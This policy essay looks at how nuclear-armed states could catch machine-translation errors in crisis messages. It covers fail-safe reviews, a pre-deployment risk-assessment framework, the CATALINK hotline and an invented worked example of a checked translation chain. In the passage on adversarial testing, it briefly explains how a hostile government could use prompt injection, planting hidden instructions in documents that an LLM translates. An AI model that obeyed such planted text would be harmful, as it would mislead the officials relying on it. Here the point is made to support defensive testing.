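A duty officer who receives a machine-translated threat needs a procedure for handling it, and the pledges of human control do not include one. Several organisations have proposed inspections of nuclear systems, tests for new software and a new kind of hotline. The proposals mainly address early warning, cyberattacks and broken communications, so any account of how each would catch a mistranslated sentence is partly inference.

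### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent inspection of whether a country's nuclear weapons and related systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct new reviews that take account of AI. Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the American organisation, argues that AI undermines three assumptions behind earlier reviews: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgement is central to decisions, and that engineers can test new technology adequately. Commercial firms build the leading models, but their staff generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

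For translation, the main advantage of these reviews is their wide scope. Williams includes intelligence analysis and decision support among the places where AI could affect how leaders interpret a warning, while several of the pledges cover only the final decision. A review team could take a sample of foreign texts that had reached senior officials, trace each one back to the original, and record where software had translated or summarised it. The sample would have to be large, because if one report in 100 contained undeclared machine-written text, a sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including one, and the team would need about 300 for a 95% chance.

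Most of the cost of a review would be paying specialists with security clearance, and the government would have to show them some of its most secret systems. Repairs, such as NORAD's $16 million test facility, could cost much more. Reviews happen only at intervals, while suppliers replace models within months, so a team could approve a translation program shortly before the supplier replaced it. A government could repeat part of the review whenever a supplier changes the model.

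The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check that they follow good practice. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* describes a project in which the Association is working with a research group at Berkeley and a European think tank to produce a list of specific options.

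In September 2026 the Association held an event called "Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations", and its journal, *Arms Control Today*, published an article with the same title that November. In his remarks at the event, Shanahan again warned of AI's indirect influence, including by "shaping what commanders believe to be true" (*Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, 2026). If he is right, an audit limited to the nuclear command system will miss much of the problem.

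### Testing software before it enters service

*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its policy fellows, proposes a standard assessment for any AI that the United States adds to NC3 or to the upkeep of its warheads. Strategic Command, the research agency DARPA, two Pentagon policy offices, and the agency that maintains the warheads would write the assessment, which Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office would then apply. The memo also proposes giving DARPA and the AI office seats on the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves requirements for the American arsenal, because the council lacks members who specialise in AI.

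The assessment would have three parts. Testers would first measure how often a model invents things when given the kind of material it would handle in service. They would then watch operators use it in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. Finally, they would attack the system to see how the software and its users reacted.

The third part matters for translation because LLMs can be attacked through prompt injection, which hides instructions to a model in the text it processes. A hostile government writes its own messages and could plant documents for foreign analysts to find, so it could easily attempt this against an LLM that translates or summarises them.

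A test of translation would also need many sentences, because serious errors may be rare. To show with 95% confidence that a program distorts fewer than one threat in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 suitable sentences in a row without a serious error, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. If a linguist took 20 minutes to write and check each sentence, the set would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year, for each language. This work would cost little compared with the American nuclear modernisation programme, which the memo puts at $1.7 trillion or more over 30 years. Testers could reuse the sentences on later models if they kept them out of the suppliers' training data.

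This framework would be less independent than a fail-safe review because Strategic Command would be assessing systems that it operates and wants to modernise. But the framework would apply before software entered service, when rejecting a program is easiest. Neither check would be enough alone. In his 2025 article, Shanahan called exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient" because no simulation can capture the whole nuclear command system in a real crisis.

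In the defence authorisation act for 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. That statement covers only the carrying out of an order, but a mistranslation would do harm before the president gave one.

### New crisis links

Careful translation cannot help if the link meant to carry the message has failed. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit organisation, is designing a backup hotline called CATALINK, from "cataclysm" and "link". According to the Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), the idea came from a January 2019 workshop at Stanford, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested building a hotline from very simple hardware and software. CATALINK would supplement existing hotlines.

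The Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK* describes a messaging system in which a leader would type a message on the Puck, a small device built only for this purpose. A second component, the Broker, would choose a route. If ordinary networks were down, it would use a permanent worldwide network of relays on several wavelengths. The text should arrive within minutes. Two leaders could exchange messages only after their governments had exchanged encryption keys in person, which should make a forged message much harder to send. Each government would build its own devices from a public design, with parts from suppliers it trusted.

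Like the 1963 hotline, CATALINK would deliver the sender's exact words, so the receiver could return to the original. But its designers' published descriptions do not mention translation, and a link among nine nuclear-armed states would need far more of it. Even if India and Pakistan wrote in English, the nine would use six languages, and translators would have to cover 30 directions, such as Korean into Hebrew, compared with two between Washington and Moscow. A message to several leaders would need several translations, so one leader might read "may" where another read "will".

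Governments would be tempted to fill the gaps with translation software. They would have to keep it off the Puck, because the designers want users to know what every line of code does, and nobody can inspect a neural network that way. Staff could run the software on another secure computer, but pasting the message into a public website would expose the text that the encryption is meant to protect.

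The Institute for Security and Technology's *The CATALINK Brief* (April 2026) names no nuclear-armed state that has adopted CATALINK, and lists further technical design and diplomatic support as the next steps. The Swiss and German foreign ministries are supporting the project through 2027. The European Leadership Network describes CATALINK as past the conceptual stage and ready for the nuclear-armed states to evaluate. This is compatible with the brief, since prototype code is already public. The brief gives no price. Grosse aimed for a comparatively low cost. The relay network, which the states would own and maintain together, would probably cost much more than the devices.

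Officials and experts from nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan, discussed the idea in London in May 2023. Wehsener and Mishra (2023) report in *Strengthening Resilience in 21st Century Crisis Communications* that some participants objected that certain governments do not want open channels because they gain an advantage from the risk of war. Others wanted to update existing hotlines first, such as the one between the Indian and Pakistani foreign secretaries. Some thought a link between military commanders might be more useful than one between leaders, and pointed to the lines that American and Russian forces used to avoid each other in Syria, where lives were immediately at stake.

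These objections are mostly political, and better engineering will not resolve them. Updating old hotlines first seems sensible for translation too, because their staff already know the other side's language and habits.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the agreement has no enforcement or verification, and treats it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step to reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate. The American account refers to "SI incidents", where SI stands for superintelligence. That term would hardly cover a faulty translation program, so the two governments would need to agree on what to report.

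Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, has proposed a dedicated military hotline for such incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. Like the glossaries diplomats have negotiated, the definition would help only if military officers on both sides used it.

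### When machine translation is acceptable

A ban on machine translation would be hard to enforce and would deprive analysts of a useful tool. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), which discusses AI in general, accepts some uses, such as planning and predicting when equipment will need maintenance, but gives priority to avoiding catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists memo likewise recommends stricter oversight where a failure could affect escalation.

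The limits for translation could depend on how much harm an error would do and on whether anyone will act before a person has read the original. The table illustrates such a rule, which is not any government's policy.

| Text | What software may do | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of articles and manuals | Translate them for searching | Read the original of anything an analyst quotes |
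| Notice of a rocket launch | Translate it and extract the dates and coordinates | Compare those figures with the original |
| Intelligence report quoting a foreign official | Draft the translation | Approve the quoted sentences before the report leaves the office |
| Leader's message in a crisis | Provide a second reading | Make the translation that the leader receives |

A text can move down this table. An analyst might find a sentence in a machine-translated manual during peacetime, and an adviser might quote it to a president two years later. Anyone who copied the sentence would therefore have to include the software's name and the words "no linguist has checked this".

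The main cost would be staff. Keeping one linguist on duty at all times takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take leave. An English-speaking government that wanted two on duty for each of the other five languages on a nine-country link would need about 50 linguists. At an assumed $200,000 each, that would cost $10 million a year, less than 0.02 per cent of the average annual cost of American nuclear modernisation. Recruiting people who know Korean, understand military vocabulary and can get a security clearance would probably be harder than funding their posts.

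### Illustration: one message through a checked chain

In this invented example, Beijing sends Washington a message during a naval crisis. One sentence reads *Chuanzhi bu cheli haixia, wo jun jiang caiqu biyao cuoshi*, which word for word means "vessels not withdraw strait, our forces will take necessary measures". The programs' output and the timings below are also invented.

The receiving computer logs the message and keeps the Chinese text at the top of a page that will go to the president. A translation program then adds "The vessels have not left the strait. Our forces will take necessary measures." The page labels the translation as machine output and gives the program's name and version.

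A duty linguist translates the Chinese without looking at the program's version, because it might influence her. She writes, "If the vessels do not leave the strait, our forces will take necessary measures." The Chinese has no word for "if", but she thinks most readers would supply it here. Under the program's reading, the time for leaving may have passed, but under hers the ships can still avoid whatever Beijing is planning.

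The page now shows both versions with the difference marked. A second linguist checks the threat against a short list: who will act, against whom, on what condition, by when, and how. He agrees that the sentence is conditional and notes that it does not specify whose vessels it covers, a deadline, or the use of force. "Necessary measures" is as vague in Chinese as in English, so he leaves it vague.

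The president receives the Chinese text, the linguist's translation and these notes on one page. Washington then asks Beijing to confirm the meaning: "We understand that your forces will take no action if the vessels leave. Is that correct, and is there a deadline?" Washington rewords the message because Beijing could agree with the original sentence without revealing that the two sides understood it differently.

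The table gives a possible time budget in minutes. Attaching the original and the label adds no time, and the program runs while the first linguist reads.

| Step | With hours available | With 15 minutes | With 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linguist translates | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Staff compare the versions | 3 | 1 | Drop |
| Linguist checks threats and conditions | 8, by a second linguist | 4, by a second linguist | 1, by the first linguist |
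| Adviser briefs the president | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **Total before the president can respond** | **20** | **11** | **4** |
| Sender confirms the meaning | 40 or more | Ask, but do not wait | Ask if someone is free |

When time is short, staff should first drop the wait for the sender's answer, because it takes longest and depends on the other government. They should next drop the second linguist and the comparison with the program. In every case, they should keep the original, the label and one linguist's check of the threat. If no linguist is available, staff should note this on the page in large letters and keep a comparison between two programs, although it is a poor substitute.

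This message has no deadline, so the president could take an hour over it. Few messages would need the five-minute version. The exception is a message that arrives while the warning system is reporting missiles. CATALINK could then carry, in all six languages, numbered messages like those that Washington and Moscow agreed on in the 1970s.

### Objections to the chain

Twenty minutes may seem a long delay when television is already reporting a threat. Staff could send up a quick translation first, as Johnson's staff did in 1967, as long as it marked the words in doubt. If a correction arrives after the advisers have begun to argue about "will take necessary measures", what they already believe makes it harder for them to accept.

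A second program is a weak check if both programs learned from similar text. If, for example, the first distorts 20 of every 1,000 threats and the second repeats 60% of those errors, the two will agree on 12 wrong translations. An officer who treats agreement as confirmation will be more confident in those 12 than with one program alone. As with the NORAD screens in 1979, agreement is good evidence only if the sources can fail separately. A linguist is more independent of the first program, but even bilingual readers can miss errors without rules on what to check, so the second linguist has a list.

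Showing reviewers every difference between two translation programs would make the important ones hard to find. Suppose an intelligence office receives 200 foreign texts a day, each ten sentences long, and the programs differ in wording on 30% of the 2,000 sentences. At two minutes each, the 600 alerts would take 20 hours to review. If the software showed only differences in who acts, conditions, negation, deadlines and the strength of a threat, and these affected 2% of sentences, the 40 alerts would take 80 minutes. But this filter would miss a word such as *weishe* if both programs translated it as "deterrence", so someone would still have to read a random sample of the sentences without alerts.

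Some senders are vague on purpose. Beijing may have written "necessary measures" so that it could respond with a protest, a blockade or an attack, and no translator can remove that uncertainty without inventing something. Asking for clarification can make matters worse. If Washington asks "Do you mean military force?", Beijing may feel it has to say yes to avoid looking weak, and so commit itself. Asking about the condition and the deadline is safer, because a clear answer gives both sides a way to avoid a clash. An evasive answer would at least show that the vagueness was not a translation error.

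The hardest objection is that a leader may ignore the process. Wehsener and Mishra report that officials sometimes use WhatsApp and Signal for private diplomacy in a crisis, usually on personal phones. Participants in London thought such backchannels would remain important. A president could also paste a foreign leader's post into a chatbot, or telephone the other leader with an interpreter who has had no time to prepare.

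Staff cannot prevent a president from relying on an unchecked translation, but they can deliver the checked version quickly enough that the president has less reason to do so. After a private conversation, they could send a written summary over the hotline and ask the other side to correct it. A better translation will not stop a leader who wants an excuse to escalate, but advisers with the original in front of them would find it easier to object.

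### What governments have tried

Some parts of the chain are decades old, while others exist only on paper.

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| Original text beside the translation | In use on the Washington–Moscow hotline in 1967 |
| Expert checks the threat in the original | Llewellyn Thompson did this for Johnson in 1967 |
| Numbered messages with agreed translations | The United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in the 1970s |
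| Labels on machine-written text | CNN's sources said in 2026 that the US services had no common standard for catching AI errors |
| Translating back to find errors | Researchers have tested it, but on subjects such as ancient texts |
| Fail-safe reviews that cover AI | Proposed, with earlier reviews of older technology as a model |
| Federation of American Scientists' framework | Proposed in a policy memo |
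| CATALINK | In design, with prototype code |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September 2026 |

The historical evidence is encouraging but limited. Thompson's check is one well-documented success, which shows that the method can work under pressure but not how often it would. Nobody has published a test of the full chain on diplomatic threats.

Two governments that share a hotline could cheaply start a record of translation errors. Instead of the harmless practice texts of the 1960s, they could exchange an invented warning once a month, return their translations, and mark each other's mistakes. Over a few years, the record would show which words cause trouble for the translators and any software they use. The two sides would have to run the exercise on a separate line and mark every page as practice, to keep an invented threat from reaching a live system and being mistaken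 for a real one, as happened at NORAD in 1979.
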